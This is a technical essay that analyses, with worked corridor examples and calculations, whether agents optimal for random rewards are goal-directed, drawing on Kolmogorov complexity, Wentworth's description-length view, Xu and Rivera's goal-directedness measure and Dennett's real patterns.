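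Allowing unlimited running time creates a problem for Campolo's argument, however. Most lookup tables are incompressible, as Campolo says, but a short minimax program can print the complete table for tic-tac-toe, so that table has a short description. Shah's two players follow the same policy, so $K(\pi \mid D)$ is the same for both. Description length separates them only if we compare their designs across different rules or boards.

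A measure that counts running time could change the answer, depending on how it counts. Leonid Levin proposed adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length. If training takes $10^{23}$ steps, that adds only about 76 bits to the 400,000 bits of training code. But if we require the program to produce each move within a second, it can't run a year of self-play first. The shortest description we know of is then the network itself, at a billion bytes (8 billion bits).

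That is still far smaller than a lookup table for chess, which would need more than $10^{40}$ entries. So under a strict time limit the network would still count as a compressed policy, but the compression would no longer come from the goal "win at chess". In the corridor, the exit-seeker passes easily, because comparing its cell number with 70 takes almost no time. With random rewards, a time limit favors the table even more, because a planner has to compare routes before it can answer and the table doesn't.

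The short description is also weak evidence about what happens inside the network. *Goals and short descriptions* points out that a preference for short policies makes training more likely to pick an algorithm that is itself an optimiser. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes that this happens much in practice, arguing that the programs modern training finds are much less likely to involve search than people commonly believe.

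### Making the world short instead

Another account of optimisation also uses description length, but it is much more favourable to counting a reward function of random numbers as a goal. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), proposes that to optimise a system is to reduce the number of bits needed to represent its state in a particular code. The length that matters is that of the description of the world's state, not of the agent's policy or reward.

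The idea relies on a standard result about codes. The best code for a probabilistic model $M$ uses $-\log_2 P(x \mid M)$ bits for state $x$, so likely states get short code words. Morse code similarly gives the common letter "e" a single dot and the rarer "q" four symbols. In Wentworth's example of building a house, the model makes a finished house likely, so the house has a short code word and piles of lumber have long ones. The builders therefore shorten the world's description as they work. The model needn't be accurate, because Wentworth uses it as a target for the world to match.

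Two models are involved. $M_1(\theta)$ is the actual distribution of world states $X$ when the agent makes the choices $\theta$, and $M_2$ is the model that fixes the code. To optimise is to choose $\theta$ so that the average of $-\log_2 P(X \mid M_2)$ is as small as possible. Now take any utility function $u$ on a finite set of states, pick any positive number $\alpha$, and define

$$P(x \mid M_2) = \frac{2^{\alpha u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x 2^{\alpha u(x)}$$

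These values are positive and add up to 1, so they are valid probabilities. The code length of a state is then

$$-\log_2 P(x \mid M_2) = \log_2 Z - \alpha u(x)$$

Since $\log_2 Z$ is the same for every state, whatever maximises expected utility also minimises the expected number of bits. Conversely, whatever minimises the expected number of bits maximises expected utility, with $\log_2 P(x \mid M_2)$ as the utility function. In an infinite world $Z$ may be infinite, which Wentworth handles by taking limits of finite cases. A reader pointed out that the neuroscientist Karl Friston turns utilities into probabilities in essentially this way.

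The derivation does not require $u$ to have a pattern. In the earlier example of cells 41 to 45, we can define the utility as the reward of the cell where the agent ends up. If we set $\alpha$ to 1/16, so that 16 points of reward are worth one bit, the code lengths are as follows.

| Cell | Reward | Code length |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 17 | 14.20 bits |
| 42 | 203 | 2.58 bits |
| 43 | 88 | 9.77 bits |
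| 44 | 240 | 0.27 bits |
| 45 | 9 | 14.70 bits |

An agent that starts in one of these cells at random has an average code length of 8.30 bits. Once it has walked to cell 44, the length is 0.27 bits. Wentworth splits the average into the entropy of $X$, which measures how unpredictable the state is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual distribution is from the target:

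$$E[-\log_2 P(X \mid M_2)] = H(X) + D_{KL}(M_1 \,\|\, M_2)$$

Entropy falls from 2.32 bits at the start to zero at the end, and divergence falls from 5.98 bits to 0.27. By this standard the agent is optimising, as the builders are.

"Short" here means short in the chosen code, which need not match our ordinary sense of simplicity. One reader raised the case of somebody who wants a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible, even though every extra hole makes the wall more complex. Wentworth answered that one could use a code that gives smooth walls even longer code words than walls full of cubbyholes.

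But someone has to specify the code. We can recover the five rewards from just the code lengths, $\alpha$ and $Z$, so the code is as arbitrary as the rewards. Writing down the code for the whole corridor takes about 800 bits, while a code for the exit reward takes little more than the name of the exit. Another reader, ForensicOceanography, made a similar point in the comments, warning that the right model might be very unintuitive and need a long description.

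A reader called localdeity illustrated the problem with an example. Suppose the state of the world takes 100 bits to describe, and someone hates $2^{98}$ of the possible states, chosen at random, and likes all the others equally. It takes 99.58 bits to specify one of the liked states, so satisfying this person shortens the description by only 0.42 bits. localdeity objected that this is not much of a "description length minimisation". Wentworth regarded the small number as an advantage of the theory, because these preferences are easy to satisfy and rarely conflict with anyone else's.

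Neither of them counted the length of the preferences themselves. Because the hated states follow no pattern, specifying them would take about $10^{30}$ bits (own calculation). Wentworth's figure measures how much the agent has to narrow down the world, while Campolo's measures the length of a description of the agent's target, so a target can be very easy to hit and still need an extremely long description.

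Wentworth hopes that the reformulation will give utility functions a meaning beyond ranking outcomes, because it lets us describe the agent as trying to make the world look like $M_2$. A few words can describe $M_2$ when the agent is trying to build a house, but with the random rewards, $M_2$ is a list of 100 probabilities, and anyone who wants to know what the agent is trying to bring about has to read the list.

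## Is an agent that is optimal for random rewards no better than a lookup table?

Campolo's inequality leaves open whether random rewards lead to policies that take as long to describe as a lookup table. The policy can have a far shorter description than the reward list, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. How much shorter depends on the discount factor and on whether the corridor stays the same. (All figures for corridors are again own calculations.)

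### Three cells

A corridor of three cells is small enough to work through in full. The agent has two choices in cell 1, three in cell 2 and two in cell 3, which makes 12 policies. Specifying one of them takes $\log_2 12$, or about 3.58 bits. We can write each policy as three letters, so that RSL means "step right in cell 1, stay in cell 2, step left in cell 3".

If the three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous range, ties have probability zero and the six possible orders of the rewards are equally likely. A myopic agent moves to whichever cell within reach has the highest reward, so its policy depends only on this order. If cell 2 has the highest reward, the agent enters it from either side and stays there, whichever cell comes second, so two of the six orders lead to RSL. Each of the other four orders leads to a different policy.

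A far-sighted agent ignores even more of the reward. Suppose the rewards in cells 1, 2 and 3 are 200, 10 and 150. A myopic agent in cell 3 stays there, because the only other cell it can reach in one step gives 10. An agent with a discount factor above about 0.74 walks through cell 2 to reach the 200. With a discount factor close enough to 1, an agent always walks to the best cell and stays there, so only three policies remain, one for each cell that could be the best.

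| Policy | Rewards that make a myopic agent follow it | Probability if myopic | Probability if far-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSL | cell 2 highest | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| SLL | cell 1 highest, then 2, then 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| SLS | cell 1 highest, then 3, then 2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| SRS | cell 3 highest, then 1, then 2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| RRS | cell 3 highest, then 2, then 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| The other seven | none | 0 | 0 |

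An efficient code assigns shorter code words to more likely policies. The average length is $\tfrac{1}{3}\log_2 3 + \tfrac{4}{6}\log_2 6$, or about 2.25 bits, for the myopic agent and $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, for the far-sighted agent. Both are less than the 3.58 bits needed for an arbitrary policy. The seven policies that never occur are the ones already ruled out for rewards on cells, which move back and forth between two neighbouring cells or stay put in both.

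### A hundred cells

In the corridor of 100 cells, the far-sighted agent's policy is again "go to the best cell and stay there". Specifying that cell takes about 6.6 bits, while the reward list takes 800. If cell 70 happens to have the highest of the 100 random rewards, this policy is identical to the exit-seeker's, so any measure of the policy string gives both agents the same value.

When the rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 255, two or more cells share the highest reward in about 18% of draws, and the description then needs a few more cell numbers.

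The larger qualification is that the agent must be far-sighted enough to leave a good cell for a distant, better one. Suppose cell 70 has a reward of 255, cell 20 has 253, and the 49 cells between them have 127 each. To reach cell 70, an agent in cell 20 has to give up 126 points a step for 49 steps, and it then gains 2 points a step from then on. This is worthwhile only if the discount factor exceeds about 0.9997. At 0.9, the agent stays in cell 20.

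At these intermediate discount factors, the corridor splits into stretches, each with one cell where the agent comes to rest. A description has to include the resting cells and the borders between stretches. Five resting cells and four borders take nine cell numbers, or about 60 bits.

The myopic agent is the extreme case, with about 34 resting cells on average. Its policy can't be very short, because the moves in cells 2, 5, 8 and so on up to 98 alone carry about 52 bits. These 33 cells have no neighbours in common, so their moves are independent, and each is equally likely to be L, S or R. The policy is still shorter than an arbitrary table, because the move in one cell affects which moves are possible and likely in the next. A code that uses only the previous move to predict the next needs about 103 bits.

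| Cells | 8-bit reward list | Arbitrary policy | Myopic agent's policy | Far-sighted agent's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 bits | 157 bits | 52 to 103 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 8,000 bits | 1,584 bits | 528 to 1,040 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 10,000 | 80,000 bits | 15,848 bits | 5,283 to 10,408 bits | 13.3 bits |

The last two columns are averages over random draws. The average Kolmogorov complexity can differ from them by a constant, which accounts for the length of the program that describes how the policy arises.

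So Campolo's conclusion holds for the myopic agent, whose policy description grows in proportion to the corridor's length, though it is somewhat shorter than a typical lookup table. It fails for the far-sighted agent, whose policy can be described as briefly as the exit-seeker's. This is odd if description length is supposed to track goals, but it fits one common intuition, since the agent that gives up reward now for more later is also the one whose behaviour we can describe briefly.

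The far-sighted agent also does well when we compare designs across several corridors. Naming the best cell in each of ten separate reward draws takes about 66 bits, the same as naming ten unmarked exits. The exit-seeker has an advantage only when the exits are marked.

### What happens when the corridor changes?

"Go to cell 70" is a complete description only while cell 70 is there. Suppose an experimenter takes it out and joins cell 69 to cell 71. The far-sighted agent now walks to the cell with the second-highest reward. If the experimenter keeps removing the agent's current favourite, its successive destinations reveal its ranking of all 100 cells. There are $100!$ possible rankings, so specifying one takes about 525 bits. (This assumes that no two cells have the same reward. Ties are common with eight-bit rewards but rare with sixteen-bit ones.)

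The 525-bit ranking gives the agent's destination for each of the roughly $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ sets of cells the experimenter could leave in place. A lookup table with a separate entry for each set would be too large to be practical. The exit-seeker's rewards determine far fewer destinations, because once its exit is gone, every remaining cell gives −0.01 and it has no reason to go anywhere.

Walls would reveal less than removals, because an agent between two walls compares only the cells in one unbroken stretch. Specifying the best cell in every possible stretch takes at most 189 bits in total.

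The experimenter could also keep all the cells and change how they connect, for example by shuffling their order. Each cell keeps its reward, but the old string of moves no longer works. A lookup table needs 157 new bits for every layout, while the same 800-bit reward list works for all of them. Five tables take 787 bits and six take 944, so the reward list is shorter from the sixth layout on.

This assumes that the agent makes a new plan for each layout, or that engineers retrain it each time. A network that has learned one layout may repeat its old moves in a new one. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* distinguishes the minimax program from the lookup table by changing the rules of the game. Shuffling the corridor distinguishes a planner with random rewards from its lookup table in the same way.

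The sixth layout isn't a firm threshold, however, because several rival descriptions are better than a pile of separate tables:

- The reward list needs a program that turns it into moves. If that program takes 2,000 bits, as in the earlier example of training code, the list overtakes the tables only at the eighteenth layout.
- A myopic agent's tables can be compressed to about 103 bits each, which moves the threshold from the sixth layout to the eighth.
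- A myopic agent only needs to know which of two cells is better, so the 525-bit ranking replaces the 800-bit list. It is shorter than separate 157-bit tables from the fourth layout on.
- For a far-sighted agent in a shuffled corridor, "go to cell 70" still works. It takes 6.6 bits plus a rule for finding the cell, so the reward list never catches up.

The last rival is less convincing when there is more than one way to reach cell 70. Suppose the layout is a ring, and the agent can reach cell 70 either through one cell with a reward of 17 or through two cells with rewards of 88 and 203. Over the first three steps, the short route gives $17 + 255 + 255 = 527$ and the long route gives $88 + 203 + 255 = 546$, so a sufficiently far-sighted agent takes the long route. We can't predict this from the name of the best cell or from the ranking, because the choice depends on the actual numbers.

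Even so, the reward list is shorter than a lookup table only when it covers many layouts. On a ring of 100 cells, the agent goes clockwise from some cells and anticlockwise from the rest, so the table needs only the position of one border for each new ring, or about 6.6 bits. The 800-bit reward list becomes shorter at about the 120th ring. The case for the list as the best description is strongest when the layouts vary widely and the agent often has to weigh a loss now against a gain later.

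None of these descriptions covers a cell that nobody has seen before, but an observer can still make some predictions if someone adds cell 101 with a new random reward. Before its reward is known, the new cell has a 1 in 101 chance of being the best, so it is safe to predict that a far-sighted agent will still go to the same cell as before. A myopic agent in cell 100 has a 1 in 3 chance of moving into the new cell. If someone adds 100 new cells, even the far-sighted agent's destination changes with probability one half. The exit-seeker remains predictable, because an observer who can recognise an exit knows what it will do in the new part of the corridor.

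### How many rewards make a policy optimal?

The three-cell table suggests another way to compare agents with lookup tables, which is to ask how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a random reward than from choosing moves at random. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera turn this comparison into a measure of goal-directedness. They define three ways of generating a policy.

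Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks every move at random, which produces a random lookup table. Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws a random reward for every state or transition and takes a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for those rewards. Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) does the same but gives substantial rewards to only some states or transitions and leaves the rest at or near zero. Xu and Rivera use this sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity.

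The measure is a ratio of probabilities. For a policy $\pi_0$,

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{URS})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{UPS})}$$

In the three-cell corridor, UPS gives every policy a probability of 1/12, so $G$ is 12 times the probability in the earlier table. For a myopic agent, RSL has a $G$ of 4, four other policies have 2, and the remaining seven have 0. For a far-sighted agent, the three "go to the best cell" policies have 4 and the other nine have 0.

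In larger environments nobody can go through all the rewards, so Xu and Rivera estimate $G$ indirectly. Toss a fair coin, and generate a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given policy came from URS is

$$P(\text{URS} \mid \pi_0) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}P(\pi_0 \mid \text{URS})}{\tfrac{1}{2}P(\pi_0 \mid \text{URS}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\pi_0 \mid \text{UPS})}$$

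The halves cancel, and dividing top and bottom by $P(\pi_0 \mid \text{UPS})$ turns the right-hand side into $G/(G+1)$. Solving for $G$ gives

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\text{URS} \mid \pi_0)}{1 - P(\text{URS} \mid \pi_0)}$$

A classifier trained to predict which method produced a policy therefore also estimates $G$. For RSL, the correct probability is $4/5$, which gives $G = 0.8/0.2 = 4$, as before.

By this measure, an agent that is optimal for random rewards can score well above a random table, even if its rewards have no pattern. But the score depends on what the rewards are attached to. Xu and Rivera's detailed definition draws a separate reward for each transition. In the three-cell corridor, a myopic agent would then compare a separate set of rewards in each cell. Its moves would be independent and equally likely, so each of the 12 policies would have a probability of 1/12 and a $G$ of exactly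 1, making this agent no better than a lookup table.

Far-sightedness again makes a difference. With transition rewards, a far-sighted agent settles into the loop with the highest average reward, which can now be a shuttle between two cells. If the rewards are uniformly distributed, each of the three policies that end by staying in one cell has a probability of 5/21 and a $G$ of about 2.9, while each of the two that end in a shuttle has a probability of 1/7 and a $G$ of about 1.7. A shuttle is less often the best loop because the average of two random rewards is less likely to be extreme than a single reward. Xu and Rivera give a loose argument that myopic policies tend to have low goal-directedness, and the corridor with transition rewards is a clear example. With rewards on cells, though, the myopic agent's RSL has the same score as any far-sighted policy.

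### What the classifiers learned

Xu and Rivera tested the idea on small random environments with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every action had a deterministic outcome, and every state had an action that kept the agent there. They generated 10,000 environments and gave rewards to a random number of transitions. They computed an optimal policy for half of the environments and chose a policy at random for the other half. Then they trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart without giving them the rewards.

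The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed where it was, followed by the number of states within one step of those the agent visited, and then how long the agent travelled before it began to repeat itself. Optimal policies stayed put less often and kept more states within reach, both of which Turner and colleagues had linked to power-seeking. Combining the clues improved accuracy by only about one to four percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method.

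In the corridor with rewards on cells, staying put is a good clue if the agent is far-sighted, but not if it is myopic. A random lookup table for 100 cells stays put in about 34 of them on average, while the far-sighted agent stays put in just one. The myopic agent also averages about 34, so a classifier that only counted these cells would struggle to distinguish the myopic agent from a random table.

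The classifiers did much worse when Xu and Rivera used them to separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards on every transition. They attribute this to the classifiers and the clues. In some environments, though, the two kinds of reward may not produce different policies. Suppose one of the three cells gets a large random reward, the other two get tiny ones, and the agent is far-sighted enough to pursue even tiny differences. Each cell is still equally likely to be the best, so the same three policies occur with the same probabilities as before. The policy then contains no evidence about whether its reward was sparse, let alone whether it had a pattern.

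In another test, which bears more directly on lookup tables, they made the environments less structured, so that each action led to a random mixture of next states. They then drew 10,000 rewards. The optimal policies were spread almost evenly over the possible ones, and the most common policy appeared one to three times. Sparser rewards didn't make the spread less even. Random environments with deterministic outcomes gave a similar but slightly weaker result.

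If these environments also had 10 states and 4 actions, they allowed 1,048,576 policies. If 10,000 policies were drawn evenly from these, the most common would typically appear two or three times, so the result is consistent with an even spread. But the result would be much the same if half of the policies were impossible. The test therefore can't rule out a mild concentration, only a strong one like the far-sighted corridor's, where 100 policies out of $2.3 \times 10^{47}$ have all the probability.

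I take this to mean that the corridor's policies are short largely because of the corridor's structure. An agent can stay in any cell forever, and it can reach the best cell from anywhere by exactly one route. Without that structure, a random reward can produce a policy that looks like a random table even if the agent plans far ahead. In that case, $G$ is close to 1 for every policy, including those that are optimal for a reward the agent was actually trained on.

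Xu and Rivera also tried Taxi, a standard test environment in which an agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. A classifier could learn to separate the training sets, but its goal-directedness rating barely changed when they altered 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. They concluded that the classifier was probably responding to something like how often the taxi stayed in place, and they describe these experiments as inconclusive.

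In their last test, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. Some copies were trained with a "dense" signal, which scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and others with a "sparse" one, which scored a single random token. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their internal activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. On copies fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems, the classifier rated those trained on one token as the most sparse, those trained on ten tokens as less sparse, and the densely trained ones as the least sparse. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy above 70% for the dense signal.

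They warn that the classifier may have picked up quirks of the fine-tuning process and that they haven't shown it works on other types of model. They also had no independent way to check which models were goal-directed, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* questions whether probes of internal states can measure goal-directedness at all. The test is also weak evidence about models trained on random rewards, because both of its reward signals rewarded the model for predicting ordinary mathematical text, which is full of patterns. The signals differed in how many tokens counted.

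### Does a patterned reward teach the agent more about its world?

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove that, under certain assumptions, an observer can learn as much about the environment from an optimal policy when the reward has no pattern as when it has one. For example, if an agent heads for exits, its moves show where the walls and openings are. Under those assumptions, the moves of an agent with arbitrary tastes are just as informative, though they may seem to reveal only those tastes.

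One result concerns an observer who knows the reward but doesn't know where any action leads in an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. At the start, the observer treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal then gives the observer, on average, exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. This holds for every reward on states that isn't the same everywhere.

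The first of the proof's two parts shows that each of the $m^n$ policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Take any two policies and an environment in which the first is optimal. In every state where the two choose different actions, swap what those actions do. The second policy now moves through the world exactly as the first did before, so it is optimal in the altered environment. The swap matches environments one to one and preserves volume, so the two policies have equal shares.

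The second part shows that ties almost never matter. The difference in value between two policies is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues construct an environment in which one of the two policies does better, so the difference is not zero everywhere. The optimal policies therefore divide the space of environments into $m^n$ equal parts, and learning which part contains the true environment gives $\log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m$ bits.

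The result holds for discounted rewards, for averages over unlimited time and for sums over a fixed number of steps, with a small condition when that number is very low. It also holds if the observer starts with other beliefs, as long as relabelling the actions wouldn't change those beliefs. With 100 states and three actions in each, the figure is 158.5 bits, whether the reward function gives 1 at an exit or is a list of random numbers.

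This is consistent with the far-sighted agent's 6.6 bits, because the observer starts out knowing different things in the two cases. Suppose each cell of the corridor has one unlabelled button for each possible move, wired at random and separately in every cell. An observer who knows that the agent is heading for cell 70 can see it press a button in cell 12 and conclude that this button means "right". Each inner cell provides $\log_2 3$ bits of this kind and each end cell provides 1, which adds up to the familiar 157. An agent with random rewards reveals as much as an exit-seeker. An observer who already has the wiring diagram learns nothing about the environment from the same button presses and can learn only which cell the agent prefers.

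So the exit-seeker's policy also looks like an incompressible table to someone who doesn't know the environment. Here too, the answer depends on what Campolo's $D$ includes.

The theorem doesn't distinguish agents from lookup tables either. A table copied from an optimal policy carries exactly the same information, because the theorem applies to the policy regardless of how a system produces it. It covers only exactly optimal policies that are deterministic, use no memory and fully observe the current state. It also uses Shannon information, which is an average over many possible environments, while Campolo's argument concerns the shortest description of a particular policy. Harwood and colleagues leave a version based on algorithmic information to future work.

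## What if the reward is partly patterned and partly arbitrary?

Many rewards lie between a single exit and a list of 100 random numbers. An engineer might reward the exit and then add bonuses and penalties in a handful of other cells, for no reason that anyone could state. If a goal has to be short to state, there should be some number of these extras at which the reward stops being a goal. Counting bits doesn't reveal one. The description grows gradually with each extra, and any cut-off depends on what we compare it with. (All bit counts and corridor figures in this section are own calculations.)

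### From one arbitrary cell to a hundred

Suppose $k$ of the corridor's 100 cells have arbitrary eight-bit rewards and all the others have a reward of 0. To describe such a reward, we state $k$, pick out the $k$ cells and list their values:

$$L(k) = \log_2 101 + \log_2 \binom{100}{k} + 8k$$

The first term is the 6.7 bits needed to state a number from 0 to 100. The second is the number of bits needed to specify a choice of $k$ cells out of 100. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses the same formula for choosing $d$ items out of $m$.

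| Arbitrary cells | Choosing the cells | Listing their values | Both | Including $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 bits | 8 bits | 15 bits | 21 bits |
| 5 | 26.2 bits | 40 bits | 66 bits | 73 bits |
| 10 | 44.0 bits | 80 bits | 124 bits | 131 bits |
| 12 | 49.9 bits | 96 bits | 146 bits | 153 bits |
| 13 | 52.7 bits | 104 bits | 157 bits | 163 bits |
| 50 | 96.3 bits | 400 bits | 496 bits | 503 bits |
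| 100 | 0 bits | 800 bits | 800 bits | 807 bits |

An arbitrary policy takes 157 bits to describe, so describing the reward instead takes fewer bits with up to 12 arbitrary cells and more bits with 13 or more. Nothing else changes at 13 cells. The first arbitrary cell adds 14.6 bits to the reward's description, the thirteenth adds 10.8 and the fifty-first adds 8.0.

The crossing point also depends on the precision of the rewards. It comes after 20 special cells with four bits per reward, and after 7 with sixteen bits. Yet rounding the rewards from sixteen bits to eight may not change any moves. If all the special cells share one known reward, there are no values to list, and the description never takes more than about 103 bits, so it is always shorter than the policy.

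In longer corridors, the crossing point stays near 13% of the cells, at 128 out of 1,000 or about 1,290 out of 10,000. A fixed number of arbitrary cells therefore matters less as the corridor grows. Twelve arbitrary cells are a borderline case in a corridor of 100, but in a corridor of 10,000 they take about 240 bits to describe, compared with 15,848 for an arbitrary policy.

These figures leave out the program that turns a reward into a policy. If that program takes 2,000 bits, as in the earlier example, stating the reward is never shorter than stating the policy directly in a corridor of 100 or 1,000 cells. In a corridor of 10,000 cells, the crossing point falls from about 1,290 cells to about 1,100.

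The scale also measures the reward rather than the behaviour. A sufficiently far-sighted agent's policy takes only 6.6 bits to describe, whether the reward is arbitrary in one cell or in all of them.

### A rule and its exceptions

The formula for $L(k)$ is an example of a two-part code, which states a rule and then whatever else is needed to recover the exact data. Here the rule is "0 everywhere except in $k$ cells", and the rest lists the exceptions. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, give the example of astronomical observations, where the law of gravity is the rule and the particular measurements make up the rest. For an agent's reward, the rule would be the candidate goal, and the exceptions would be a remainder we could leave out when naming the goal.

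But we need some way to decide what belongs in the rule. Any exception can be written into it, until the rule is the whole list and nothing remains. In the early 1970s, Kolmogorov proposed a function that shows what each such move gains. Let $x$ be the actual reward list and let a model be any finite set $S$ of lists that includes $x$. Describing the model takes $K(S)$ bits, and picking out $x$ from the set takes $\log_2 |S|$ more. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the smallest possible remainder when the model may take at most $\alpha$ bits:

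$$h_x(\alpha) = \min_S \{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\; K(S) \le \alpha\}$$

Suppose cell 70 is the exit and has a bonus of 100, and a random whole number from 0 to 3 is added to the reward of every cell, including the exit. The very crude model "every reward lies between 0 and 103" leaves a remainder of 670 bits. The slightly longer model "one cell has a bonus of 100, and the noise runs from 0 to 3" leaves a remainder of only 207 bits, of which 200 are for the noise and 6.6 are for the position of the exit. A few more bits in the model therefore reduce the remainder by 463 bits.

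Once the model captures the pattern, making it longer no longer shortens the total description. Writing the first cell's noise into the model, for example, lengthens it by two bits and shortens the remainder by two. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the model at this point the minimal sufficient statistic. Simpler models miss some of the regularity in the data, and more complex ones start to include its noise. In this example, the split between pattern and noise is well justified and matches the agent's behaviour. At a discount factor of 0.99, the noise doesn't change any of the agent's moves, and it walks to the exit from every cell.

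If the noise instead ranges from 0 to 255, the exit's total reward is still below 256 in 61% of draws, and the exit looks like any other cell. Mentioning its bonus then makes the description longer, because listing the rewards takes 800 bits either way. The best model is "every reward lies between 0 and 255", and everything else is remainder. In the other 39% of draws, the exit's reward is higher than any other cell's, and if it is high enough, mentioning it saves bits. A sufficiently far-sighted agent settles in the exit in about 40% of draws. An engineer may therefore have added an exit bonus on purpose without it showing in either the reward list or the agent's behaviour.

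The length of the model at the bend is called the data's sophistication, a term from the computer scientist Moshe Koppel. As *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) explains, a random string has high complexity but low sophistication, because it has no structure to describe. Sophistication supports Campolo's conclusion better than total length does. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) objects that Kolmogorov complexity mixes structure with randomness, and an argument about total length has the same weakness. With a two-part code, the objection to the random rewards is that their rule is nearly empty. But the exit reward has low sophistication too, because its rule is short. The difference is that the exit reward's rule saves almost the whole length of the list, while the random rewards' rule saves nothing.

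The remainder can also include facts that matter to the agent. In the example with small noise, the bend comes before the model specifies cell 70, so the exit's position is left in the remainder along with the noise. Anyone trying to predict the agent needs to know that position but can ignore the noise. The structure function finds the regularities in a reward list, which aren't necessarily the facts that matter to the agent. This is less of a problem if exits are marked, since "go to the exit" then needs no cell number.

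The cut-off is also a choice. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) defines sophistication with a tolerance $c$, under which a model qualifies if the complete two-part description is at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest possible. When the noise is small, the model that doesn't mention an exit qualifies with a tolerance of 500 bits but not with 50.

Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, raises a more basic objection. If any set may serve as a model, then for ordinary strings the structure function bends almost at once, whatever structure they have. Roughly speaking, the model can be a set of strings that have programs of about the same length. This set has a short description and gives a nearly optimal two-part code, but we learn nothing about the string from it. Vereshchagin and Vitányi had proved that the structure function can take every possible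 shape. Epstein answers that the unusual shapes occur only for strings with a lot of information about which programs halt, and that nobody can find such strings in the physical world. The second claim relies on Leonid Levin's Independence Postulate, which is a conjecture.

Epstein concludes that separating a model from noise requires strict limits on which models are allowed. In the corridor, we could allow only models with a few special cells and independent noise. The method then works, but our choice of models determines what kinds of goal it can find. Practical methods also impose limits. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi replace the uncomputable Kolmogorov complexity with standard compression programs and report good results in removing noise, but a compression program can only find the regularities it was built to exploit.

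### Dennett's bar codes

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) sets a much lower bar. A pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, which lists every dot or number one by one. Nobody needs to have found the shorter description. Dennett uses this standard to defend talk of beliefs and desires, but he first introduces it with six small pictures.

Each picture has ten rows of 90 dots. A program printed alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, to make five black bars, and then added noise at one of five levels. The noise levels below come from notes on the edition of the essay reprinted in *Emergence* (Bedau and Humphreys, 2008). If we take them as the share of dots with the wrong colour, we can calculate how many bits it takes to state how many dots are wrong and which ones. The rule for the bars adds a few more bits.

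| Picture | Noise | Exceptions to the bars | Bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 80 bits | 900 bits |
| B | 10% | 427 bits | 900 bits |
| A and C | 25% | 735 bits | 900 bits |
| E | 33% | 828 bits | 900 bits |
| F | 50% | 905 bits | 900 bits |

Picture F came from the same program as the others, but its list of exceptions is longer than the bit map. Dennett thinks we should take seriously the air of contradiction in calling its bars an "indiscernible pattern". Among the other pictures, the saving over the bit map shrinks gradually. Geometry Matters shows a similar series by Tyler Millhouse, in which six increasingly noisy 65 KB images compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

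If we apply Dennett's standard to the corridor, the 800-bit reward list is the bit map. A reward with $k$ arbitrary cells then has a real pattern until $k$ reaches about 95, because even a few zeros make the description slightly shorter. Compared with an arbitrary policy, the same reward stopped being the shorter description after 12 arbitrary cells. Both comparisons are legitimate, and we can't choose between them just by asking whether there is a goal. Dennett's standard can't define a goal by itself anyway, since the bars are a real pattern and nobody would say the picture has a goal.

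Dennett also argues that two observers can describe the same data differently without either being wrong. In his example, Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer errors. If both bet on the next dot and allow for their own error rates, both can get rich. Brown may say his pattern is more real, but Jones can answer that his own takes far less work and lets him place more bets. The better choice depends on how easily they can detect each pattern, how much they lose when they are wrong, and how much effort they can spare.

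The same thing can happen with the slightly noisy exit. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent walks to the exit from every cell between 36 and 100. Near the left end of the corridor, the exit is too far away to matter much, so the agent usually settles in a cell where the noise is 3. Jones says that the agent seeks the exit, and accepts that he will be wrong about the left end. Brown also lists the other resting cells and the borders between them, which takes about 6.6 bits per cell number. Both can predict the agent much better than chance, Jones by naming a goal and Brown by giving something closer to a table.

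A third observer might care only about the type of noise. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that random data is easy to compress if we only have to reproduce its statistics. We can model coin tossing, for example, by tossing a coin. Similarly, "100 independent draws from 0 to 255" is a short and accurate description of how the unstructured reward arose. Someone could use it to build similar agents, but not to predict where this particular agent will go.

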